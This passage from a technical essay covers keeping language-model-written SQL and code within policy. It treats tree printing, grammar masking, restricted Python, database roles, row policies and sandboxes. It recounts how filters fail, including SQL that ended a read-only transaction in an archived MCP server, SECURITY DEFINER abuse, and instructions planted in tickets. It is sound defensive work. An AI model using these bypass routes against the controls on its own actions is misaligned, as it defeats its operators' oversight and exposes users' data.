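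The filter's settings can also drift from the server's. Since December 2023, the library has let callers change settings that affect parsing, including standard_conforming_strings, so the filter has to find out the server's value and pass it to the library. Lane (2026), in *Force standard_conforming_strings to always be ON*, expects client programs to need support for older servers for years. Another setting, backslash_quote, controls whether PostgreSQL accepts a backslash before a quotation mark in strings that use backslash escapes. According to PostgreSQL, whether the default value allows this depends on the client's character encoding, so the filter has to account for the encoding too.

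The library also deliberately differs from the server in a few places. It accepts a keyword that follows a parameter without a space, which is harmless for a filter because the server rejects such a query. Developers can also build the library with a different limit on name length. This is riskier because the filter could then treat two names as different when the server shortens both to the same 63 bytes.

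A well-designed filter would read the server's version and settings when it connects, and refuse to run if it doesn't support them. Even then, it would have only the syntax tree, not the information about views that SQLite's authorizer gets. The filter must also apply its rule to the whole tree, whereas the rule in Postgres MCP Pro skips function names in one kind of node, according to OSV.

### Running the approved tree

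A filter doesn't have to send the model's text to the engine at all. It can parse the text, check the tree, print the tree as new SQL and run only that, as sqldbagent does. Let print(T) be the text that the printer produces from a tree T, and let N again be the structure that the engine builds. The design then needs this:

```
for every tree T that the rule accepts and every σ in scope,
N(print(T), σ) and T agree on everything the rule examines
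```

The engine runs a new query that the filter prints from its own parse, so the filter can misread the model's text without letting through anything harmful. For example, a filter that wrongly applies PostgreSQL's comment rule to `SELECT 5--1` prints `SELECT 5`, so a MySQL server returns 5 instead of 6. The answer is wrong, but the filter has checked everything that ran. This protection disappears if the parser stores unfamiliar text as an unparsed block, as SQLGlot does for some statements, because the printer may copy the block into the new query unchanged.

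A faulty printer can also create a disagreement that wasn't there before. Suppose an analyst may see only district 7, and the filter approves this condition:

```
AND
├─ OR
│  ├─ "CRIME_TYPE" = 'THEFT'
│  └─ "CRIME_TYPE" = 'ROBBERY'
└─ "DISTRICT" = 7
```

If the printer leaves out the parentheses around the OR, the engine applies the district limit only to robberies, because AND binds more tightly than OR. The query then returns thefts from the entire city.

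Real printers make mistakes of this kind. libpg_query's maintainers have had to fix its printer for omitting parentheses and for not quoting names that needed it. pglast lists fixes since March 2026 for splitting strings at a trailing backslash and for function names that need double quotes.

The filter can parse the printed text again and reject the query if the new tree differs from the approved one. This would catch the missing parentheses but not text that the filter's parser and the engine read differently, so the second parse should use the engine's own parser if possible. A well-tested printer also helps. The documentation for the JavaScript package libpg-query recommends one whose developers have tested it on more than 23,000 statements. Unlike a test suite, reparsing checks the exact query that is about to run.

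DuckDB can run a parsed query without printing it back to SQL. One function turns a SELECT statement into a JSON tree, and another runs that tree directly, so a filter could inspect the JSON in between. This works only for SELECT statements, one at a time, and in its basic form it doesn't see changes the current transaction has made. DuckDB also has a function that prints the tree as SQL, which according to DuckDB should always be equivalent to the original, though it may look different.

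Even when the engine runs the approved tree, the filter's rule must be adequate, there must be no other path to the engine, and nothing may edit the printed text on its way there. The drawbacks are mostly practical. The filter has to reject statements that its printer can't handle, and the model needs to see the printed query because the engine's error messages refer to that version instead of the one the model wrote.

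### Templates and structured requests

The less the model can write, the easier it is to establish that the filter and the engine agree. The strictest option is a set of query templates, from which the model picks one and supplies the values. A structured request allows more variety. For the theft query, the model could write this:

```json
{
  "count_rows_in": "crime_incidents",
  "where": {"CRIME_TYPE": "THEFT", "YEAR": 2020}
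}
```

A program then checks the table and column names against a list, assembles the query from fragments that a developer wrote, and sends THEFT and 2020 separately as values. Libraries for building SQL this way already exist. jOOQ's *SQL building* describes how Java programmers can construct queries through calls in their code instead of joining strings.

The program that assembles the query is a kind of printer, so it has to meet the same condition, but only for a few query shapes that a developer can review. It should also reject requests with unknown or repeated fields, since parsers often disagree about duplicates. The drawback is that the format can't express some questions. The format above, for example, can't express a request for thefts *or* robberies, or for a count per month.

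A small SQL grammar can express much more. Hansen and Patterson showed that when rules are deleted from the full grammar, any text the remaining rules allow is still valid in the original language. The filter can check finished queries against the smaller grammar, or a system can prevent the model from writing anything outside it.

### Masking the model's choices

*GRID* takes the second approach:

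1. The developer starts with a grammar for the dialect and deletes the rules that a role doesn't need, such as those for DELETE. The system also loads the names of the tables and columns that the role may use.
2. While the model writes, an LALR(1) parser follows the text so far, including any unfinished word. (LALR(1) is a compact form of LR.)
3. Language models write in tokens of their own, often fragments of words. The system works out which of these could still lead to a complete, permitted statement.
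4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the model chooses from the rest.
5. The model can stop only when the statement is complete.

In the paper's example, an analyst may use the tables employees, employees_public and orders, but not salaries. The model has written `select * from emplo`. It can now add "yees", or just "y", but not "yer", because no permitted table name starts with "employer". It also couldn't have started the table name with "sal" or the statement with "delete".

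The paper proves that the mask keeps the text within the permitted language and never blocks a token that could lead to a valid statement. Both proofs have preconditions, and testing showed that one precondition matters in practice. A column in one test database had parentheses in its name, which the grammar didn't allow. The model could start the name but had no permitted way to finish it. The system now checks the list of names in advance.

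In an accuracy test on Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases, the mask helped a very small model a lot and a larger one only slightly:

| Model | Questions | Method | Queries that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 | no mask | 31.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 | mask | 57.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1,034 | no mask | 91.0% | 52.9% |
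| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1,034 | mask | 91.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1,034 | mask and one repair attempt | 94.5% | 55.2% |

Today's best models make fewer syntax errors, so they would probably gain even less accuracy from a mask. For them, the main reason to use one is to enforce policy. The mask blocked all 58 attempts to spell out a forbidden name where the grammar expects a name. It added about 1.5% to the time per token with 32 requests running at once.

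These results concern the system's own grammar, and the same-reading condition depends on whether that grammar matches the engine's. *GRID* states that the production grammars of PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite are LALR(1), and concludes that an LALR(1) parser is powerful enough for them. This wouldn't extend to DuckDB, whose new parser doesn't use an LALR(1) grammar. Even for the other three, a particular grammar written for the mask may not produce the same parse trees as the server. The lexers could differ too. When a piece of text matches several token types, the system picks the highest-priority one that fits the grammar at that point, and a server's lexer may not.

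The mask can't enforce column limits exactly because SQL puts column names before the FROM clause, so the model may name a column before its table. *GRID* checks the finished query, and the repair attempt in the Spider test quotes any violations back to the model.

A developer could get a sound version by removing a protected column's name from the list, along with `*` and any other construct that selects a whole row. This version would be incomplete, because the model couldn't use a harmless column with the same name in another table. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) also addresses this problem, and notes that few researchers have applied constrained decoding to security policies.

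A mask also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out many models that companies offer only as an online service. And it controls only what the model writes, so another program could still change the text or send its own.

### Rebuilding Python from permitted constructs

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a restricted form of Python. The system uses Python's own parser to build a syntax tree, which it checks against a list of constructs that the developer permits. It then executes each construct in the tree with its own code, which adds checks such as loop limits and a list of permitted functions. Calls to outside tools go through a separate proxy service with time limits. When the system stops a program, a language model explains the problem so that the model that wrote the code can try again.

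The system runs the same tree that it checks, so the two readings should match. Because it checks calls as they happen, it can also handle some of the names that Python resolves only at run time. But a program may have effects before the system stops it. In one of the paper's examples, the code calls two permitted tools, one of which adds data to a database, and then tries to open a network connection. The system blocks only the connection. This doesn't break the policy, but it can leave a task half done.

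To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues took 164 simple programming solutions and used a language model to insert faults, such as endless loops and unsafe file access. After people checked the results, there were 470 unsafe programs. STELP blocked all of them and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that looks for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%.

The comparison favours STELP because Shinde and colleagues based its configuration on the fewest permissions the safe test programs needed, then tuned it slightly. The 98.1% is therefore weak evidence of how STELP would perform on other code. The configuration permits about 25 built-in functions and eight standard modules, but no function for opening files.

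Their count of what stopped each unsafe program is more informative:

| Reason the program stopped | Programs |
|---|---|
| called a function that wasn't on the list | 311 |
| contained an obvious endless loop | 70 |
| imported a module that wasn't on the list | 22 |
| exceeded a limit on time, call depth or nested loops | 32 |
| used a forbidden construct | 5 |
| ended in an error such as a missing key or division by zero | 30 |

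The allowlist of functions did most of the blocking, and restricting the grammar stopped only five programs. The last 30 programs ended in kinds of errors that ordinary Python also produces, so they are weak evidence that the system can detect dangerous code.

The system also ran 361 programs from a separate collection and gave the same output as ordinary Python for all of them. Shinde and colleagues chose these programs because they were compatible with the configuration, so the test shows that the permitted constructs work correctly but not how much ordinary code uses them. The median slowdown was 0.19 milliseconds and the largest was 520 milliseconds.

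### Rejecting what the filter can't interpret

Every design so far will meet text that it can't handle, and a sound filter has to reject it. For SQL, this means rejecting a query if:

- the query doesn't parse in the engine's dialect;
- the tree contains a kind of node for which nobody has written a rule;
- a table or function name doesn't lead to a known object;
- the filter can't determine a setting that affects how the engine reads the query.

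This policy doesn't guarantee that the filter and the engine read a query the same way, but it prevents the filter from approving parts of the query it hasn't interpreted. This makes an adequate rule easier to write.

It is safe for a filter to refuse what it doesn't support, but not to leave out a check. In another test, *GRID*'s developers applied their system to 315 JSON schemas, which are descriptions of permitted data. The system refused 79 of them because it didn't support some of their features. It also deliberately ignores certain limits on values, and in 68 cases it accepted data that a schema forbids.

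The cost is that the filter refuses some legitimate queries. SQLGlot's 12% failure rate on PostgreSQL's test suite gives a rough warning, but a designer needs a figure for the queries that the model actually writes. One way to get it is as follows:

1. Collect queries that the model writes for real questions, and set some aside before writing the rules.
2. Run the set-aside queries on a disposable copy of the database, and keep those whose effects respect the policy.
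3. Give these to the filter, and sort the rejections by cause.
4. Let the model rewrite the rejected queries, and count the questions that remain unanswered.

Suppose the filter rejects 60 of 2,000 harmless queries, or 3%. The 95% margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points if the queries are independent. If rewriting gets 45 of the 60 accepted, 15 questions go unanswered, or 0.75% of the 2,000. Sorting the rejections by cause shows what to fix first, because a single missing rule may explain half of them. Setting queries aside avoids the problem with STELP's 98.1% figure.

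A mask steers the model towards queries the grammar allows, so it never rejects a finished query, but it may lead the model to write the wrong one. The designer should therefore measure its effect differently, by comparing the accuracy of the answers with and without the mask, as the Spider test did.

### Whether restriction defeats the purpose

Templates can't answer unforeseen questions, which are the main reason to use a model. A restricted grammar rules out far fewer of them, because it can exclude harmful effects and still allow infinitely many queries. An analyst needs to combine conditions, join tables and group results in new ways, but seldom needs to delete a table or call a function that reads files. The grammar in the Spider test covered the reference answers to all 1,034 questions. Its developers may have written it with those answers in mind, but the result shows that a modest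 grammar can cover a wide range of questions. When a question needs a query outside the grammar, the system can ask a person, and developers can add a construct once they have written a rule for it.

The objection is much stronger for general-purpose code. STELP's configuration is enough for short exercises, but a program that analyses data may need large libraries, each with hundreds of functions that need rules. A coding agent also has to run tests and build software, so restricting it enough to make a filter sound would make it much less useful.

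### The designs compared

Developers can combine these designs. For example, a PostgreSQL filter might use a matching copy of the server's parser, reject any node types it doesn't recognize, and send the server only the SQL printed from the parsed tree. None of these designs stops code from reaching the engine by a path that bypasses the filter.

| Design | Same text | Same reading | Adequate rule | No other path | Main cost |
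|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite's authorizer | yes, if the application runs the compiled statement | yes | left to the developer | open | needs an engine with such a hook |
| Copy of the engine's parser | open | while version and settings match | left to the developer | open | keeping the copy up to date |
| Printing the approved tree | yes, if nothing edits the printed text | if the engine reads it as the approved tree | left to the developer | open | printer errors |
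| Templates and structured requests | yes, if nothing edits the assembled query | easy to check for a few shapes | easier, because people can review each shape | open | unforeseen questions |
| Masked generation | open | if the grammar matches the engine's | covers statement types and tables, but not columns exactly | open | access to token probabilities |
| Rebuilt Python | yes | yes, if the rebuilding is correct | depends on the permitted functions | open | missing functions and libraries |
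| Rejecting what the filter can't interpret | open | not guaranteed | easier, because no node goes unchecked | open | refused legitimate queries |

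## Permissions and sandboxes that do not depend on reading the code

The designs described so far inspect code before it runs, but an engine can also check each action when the code attempts it. If a database account lacks permission to delete crime records, PostgreSQL refuses the deletion even if a comment, an unusual dialect or a WITH clause would have hidden it from a filter. The server has already parsed the text by then, so nobody has to predict how it will be parsed.

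In the earlier notation, such a check keeps E(s, σ) within P for every text s, so even a filter that accepts everything is sound. The same-text and same-reading conditions no longer matter. The permissions must still match the policy, and the code must not be able to bypass them. Anderson's reference monitor works this way, checking each access to data instead of the program that makes it.

### Roles with only SELECT rights

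In PostgreSQL, an administrator can grant a role (a database account) the right to SELECT from particular tables, or only from particular columns. The server checks these rights after working out which table each name refers to, so a misleading name or a changed search_path does not bypass them.

A role also has every right granted to PUBLIC, which stands for all roles. By default, these include calling most functions, creating temporary tables and reading much of the system catalogs. A function normally runs with the caller's rights, so a DELETE inside it fails if the caller can't delete. But a developer can mark a function SECURITY DEFINER, which makes it run with its owner's rights. A role with only SELECT rights can then delete rows by calling the function in a SELECT.

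Such functions are useful for giving users one narrow, controlled operation. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends revoking the public right to call them and granting it only to the roles that need it. It also recommends setting a fixed search_path for each function and not letting untrusted users create objects in any schema. Otherwise a caller could create an object with a name the function uses, and the function might run it with the owner's rights.

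According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, PostgreSQL normally checks access to the tables behind a view against the rights of the view's owner. An office assistant can therefore read a view of public phone numbers without access to the full list. But a carelessly written view can also expose a table to a role that cannot read it directly.

### Read-only transactions and replicas

A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses statements that change ordinary tables and all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands. This also stops a SECURITY DEFINER function from deleting rows, so a read-only transaction complements a restricted role. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* describes this mode as a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

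Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, now archived, tried to prevent writes by running the model's SQL in a read-only transaction and then rolling it back. Datadog Security Labs found that the client library accepted several statements at once. The SQL could therefore end the transaction and run more statements with all of the account's rights, which the read-only mode had not reduced.

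A role with only SELECT rights would have blocked the unauthorised writes, but not interference between callers. The server kept connections open and shared them between calls, so one caller could change a session setting, such as the time limit on queries, and disrupt another caller's queries. The fix was to send the text as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, and to close the connection after each call. A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code the following May and archived the project the same day, without publishing a corrected package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

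Time limits have the same weakness as read-only transactions, because a session can raise its own limit. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, from the PostgreSQL 17 manual, explains that the right to set a parameter matters only for parameters that normally require a superuser, an account with unrestricted rights. The query time limit isn't one of these. The application can enforce a dependable limit by running its own timer and canceling slow queries over a separate connection.

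A read replica is a second server that continuously copies the changes made on the main one. On a PostgreSQL replica, the read-only setting is always on, and commands that would switch a session to read-write mode produce an error, according to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*. The replica also cannot advance sequences, so a query for the next case number fails.

The replica's read-only guarantee ends if the main server fails and the replica takes over. Existing connections stay open and can then start read-write transactions, so the assistant's role needs restricted rights on the replica too. Even before a failover, a query can call functions that write to other databases or outside the database. A replica of this kind also contains every table, so it doesn't limit what a query can read. It keeps resource-intensive queries off the main server, but its data is slightly old, and those queries can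 still compete with the copying process for the replica's resources.

### Row policies and their flaws

Row-level security restricts which rows of a table a role can read or change. The table's owner writes a policy, which is a condition that PostgreSQL applies to every row. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the server evaluates the policy before any conditions or functions from the user's query, except functions the server knows can't leak information about their inputs. If row-level security is on and no policy exists, the role sees no rows.

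Several groups of users and operations fall outside the policies:

- Superusers and roles with an attribute called BYPASSRLS always bypass them.
- The table's owner normally bypasses them too, unless the owner chooses otherwise.
- Operations on the whole table, such as TRUNCATE, which empties it, depend only on ordinary rights.
- Checks that keep keys unique and references valid also ignore them. A role that can insert rows may therefore discover from an error that a hidden row exists.

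The policies therefore normally would not apply to an assistant connected through the account that created the tables. The manual also advises making a policy depend only on values in the row itself. A policy that looks up a user's clearance in another table can use an old value while somebody is changing it, and so show a row it should hide.

The engine's own enforcement has also had bugs. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10976* (2024) describes how the server planned a query for one role and reused the plan for another, sometimes applying the wrong role's policy. This could happen when an application switched roles on a single connection. Fixes in 2016 and 2023 had missed some types of query, including subqueries. An attacker had to tailor the attack to how a particular application reused plans and changed roles.

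PostgreSQL's query planner keeps statistics that include samples of real data, such as a column's most common values. *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) let a user read samples that a view or a row policy was supposed to hide. Fixes from 2017 and 2019 were incomplete. The attack required a specially made operator, so a role unable to create operators presumably couldn't have carried it out alone.

PostgreSQL disclosed more flaws in 2026. In August, *CVE-2026-14666* (2026) reported that a session could keep using an old policy after an administrator changed a role's membership. In November, PostgreSQL announced a release that fixed 52 vulnerabilities, including one that let an INSERT read rows despite a row policy. A role with only SELECT rights couldn't have exploited that flaw.

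Row-level security, like Superset's filter, has needed repeated repairs. But PostgreSQL rated its 2024 and 2025 flaws only 4.2 and 3.1 out of 10 for severity, and each could be exploited only in particular circumstances. These flaws let some users see or change rows they should not have had access to, whereas a failed filter in front of a powerful account can expose the whole database.

### Sandboxes for shell commands

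An operating system can apply the same principle to shell commands. On Linux, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. By then the shell has expanded every variable and Python has looked up every name, so the kernel receives the actual file name. An operating-system sandbox sets limits on these calls before the command starts, and every program the command launches inherits those limits.

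Linux has several mechanisms for this, which developers often combine:

- A mount namespace gives a program its own view of the file system, in which some folders are missing or read-only.
- Landlock lets a program give up access to files outside chosen folders. The program can tighten these rules later but can't undo them.
- Seccomp restricts which system calls a program can make. It sees only the memory address of a file name, so it can't make rules about particular files.
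- A network namespace can leave a program without any connection to the network.

If a coding agent can write only to its project folder, running the faulty Steam updater described earlier would delete only the project, instead of every file the user could delete. The agent can also run tests it has just written, because the same limits apply to whatever the tests do. For general-purpose code, limiting permissions avoids the choice between an unsound filter and one that rejects most useful commands.

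A sandbox can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from a mistaken one in the same folder. If the agent needs the network to download software, it can also send out any file it can read, unless the operator restricts the destinations. A database password inside the sandbox gives the agent all the rights of that account, because the database server runs elsewhere and the sandbox's restrictions don't apply there. The agent may also write a script that a developer later runs outside the sandbox. A bug in the kernel can also let a program escape. A virtual machine reduces that risk because it has its own kernel, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start.

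Database servers need such limits too. In PostgreSQL, functions run inside the server process with its operating-system permissions, according to Postgres Pro's copy of the manual chapter *Function Security*. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16239* (2026) describes a flaw that let a database user run arbitrary code as the operating-system account that runs the server. Such code can bypass roles and row policies, but a sandbox around the server would still restrict it. A filter that allows only a small part of SQL can also help by blocking the model from using many of the features where such bugs occur.

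### Whether a filter is a security boundary

AWS called its filter best-effort and the database user's permissions the effective boundary. It advised customers to give that user only the rights it needs, and especially to withhold MySQL's FILE privilege, which allows reading and writing files on the server, unless it is essential. This puts much of the responsibility on the customer, who may have chosen the product because it offered a read-only mode.

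The sql-guardrail developers argue against relying on the database alone, because it can enforce permissions but doesn't report when a model-written query contains a condition that is always true or requests a password column. They still call the database's own protections the "hard outer wall", so their objection concerns only what permissions leave undone.

The ability to require certain conditions in a query is a weak reason to use a filter, because a row policy can limit a query to one customer's rows even if the query omits the condition that sql-guardrail would demand. The filter's documentation recommends database rules for plain INSERT statements, which have no WHERE clause to check. However, a row policy checks one row at a time, so it can't enforce a rule such as "show averages only for groups of at least ten people". A view containing approved averages could enforce that rule,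 but then the model couldn't choose its own groups.

The case for filters is stronger when the aim is to limit resource use. PostgreSQL typically doesn't treat it as a vulnerability if a logged-in user overloads the server with a valid statement, and permission to read a table doesn't limit how inefficiently a user can read it. By default, sql-guardrail rejects queries with more than ten joins or a row limit above 10,000. These caps are crude, and the tool's developers concede that only the database can determine when a harmless-looking join will use a lot of resources. The caps therefore need a timer outside the session as a backup.

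Filters also give better reasons for refusing. In the manual's example, a user who requests a whole table, including one forbidden column, sees only that permission is denied for the table. A row policy usually hides rows without a message, so a model may report that a customer has no tickets when the policy has hidden them. sql-guardrail returns a reason and a suggested correction. Such details could help a model get around the filter, but this matters less if the account behind the filter has few rights.

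Neither permissions nor ordinary filters can determine the purpose of a request. The same query for email addresses could help answer a support ticket or build a marketing list. Telling these apart requires a person or a model to review the request, and a model can get it wrong.

A policy generally works as a permission if the engine can apply it using only the user's identity, the attempted action and the object or row affected. Rules about the form of the whole query require inspecting the query. For those rules, the filter is the security boundary, because restricting the account doesn't enforce them.

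### A support assistant with two tables

Suppose a company sells support software to 200 client firms, known as tenants. Each tenant has 5,000 customers, and its support staff use an assistant that writes SQL. The assistant may read the tables tickets and customers, but only the tenant's own rows and never the column password_hash. In both tables, a column called tenant holds the name of the tenant's database role. For a tenant whose role is tenant_42, an administrator could write:

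```sql
CREATE ROLE tenant_42 LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO tenant_42;
GRANT SELECT (id, tenant, name, email) ON customers TO tenant_42;

ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_rows ON tickets
  FOR SELECT USING (tenant = current_user);
CREATE POLICY own_rows ON customers
  FOR SELECT USING (tenant = current_user);
```

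The application has to log in directly as tenant_42. If it logged in through a shared account and then switched roles, the model's query might switch back. Some applications keep the tenant's number in a session setting that the policy reads, but a query can change that setting too. Either way, keeping the tenants apart would again depend on the filter.

With these grants, `SELECT * FROM customers` fails because it includes the password column. The administrator could add a view with the four permitted columns so the model can use `SELECT *`. But by default PostgreSQL reads the table with the view owner's rights. If the view's owner also owns the table, the row policy normally won't apply and the assistant will see all 1,000,000 customers. The administrator can avoid this by making the view a "security invoker" view, which uses the caller's rights.

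The company also wants each query to concern only the customer whose ticket is open, and to return at most 1,000 rows. The filter can check both rules, using a customer number that the application supplies. The rules divide like this:

| Rule | What enforces it | What a filter error could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read only these two tables | the role's rights | names of other tables, from the system catalogs |
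| Change nothing | the role's rights and a read-only transaction | temporary tables or settings, if the text can end the transaction |
| See one tenant's rows | the row policy | hints about other tenants' data, from query plans and running times |
| Never read password_hash | column rights; the view is for convenience | the column's name, but not its contents |
| See only the open ticket's customer | the filter | the tenant's other 4,999 customers and their tickets |
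| Return at most 1,000 rows | the filter, with an outside timer for slow queries | larger results and a slower server |

This assumes that the administrator has also removed the role's access to unsafe functions and that the engine has no relevant bug. PostgreSQL's manual advises that if the hints from plans and running times are a concern, it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data. A filter error could still reveal 4,999 names and email addresses, which would be a serious leak if an outsider had planted instructions in a ticket. If the account could read everything, the same error could expose a million customers and their password hashes.
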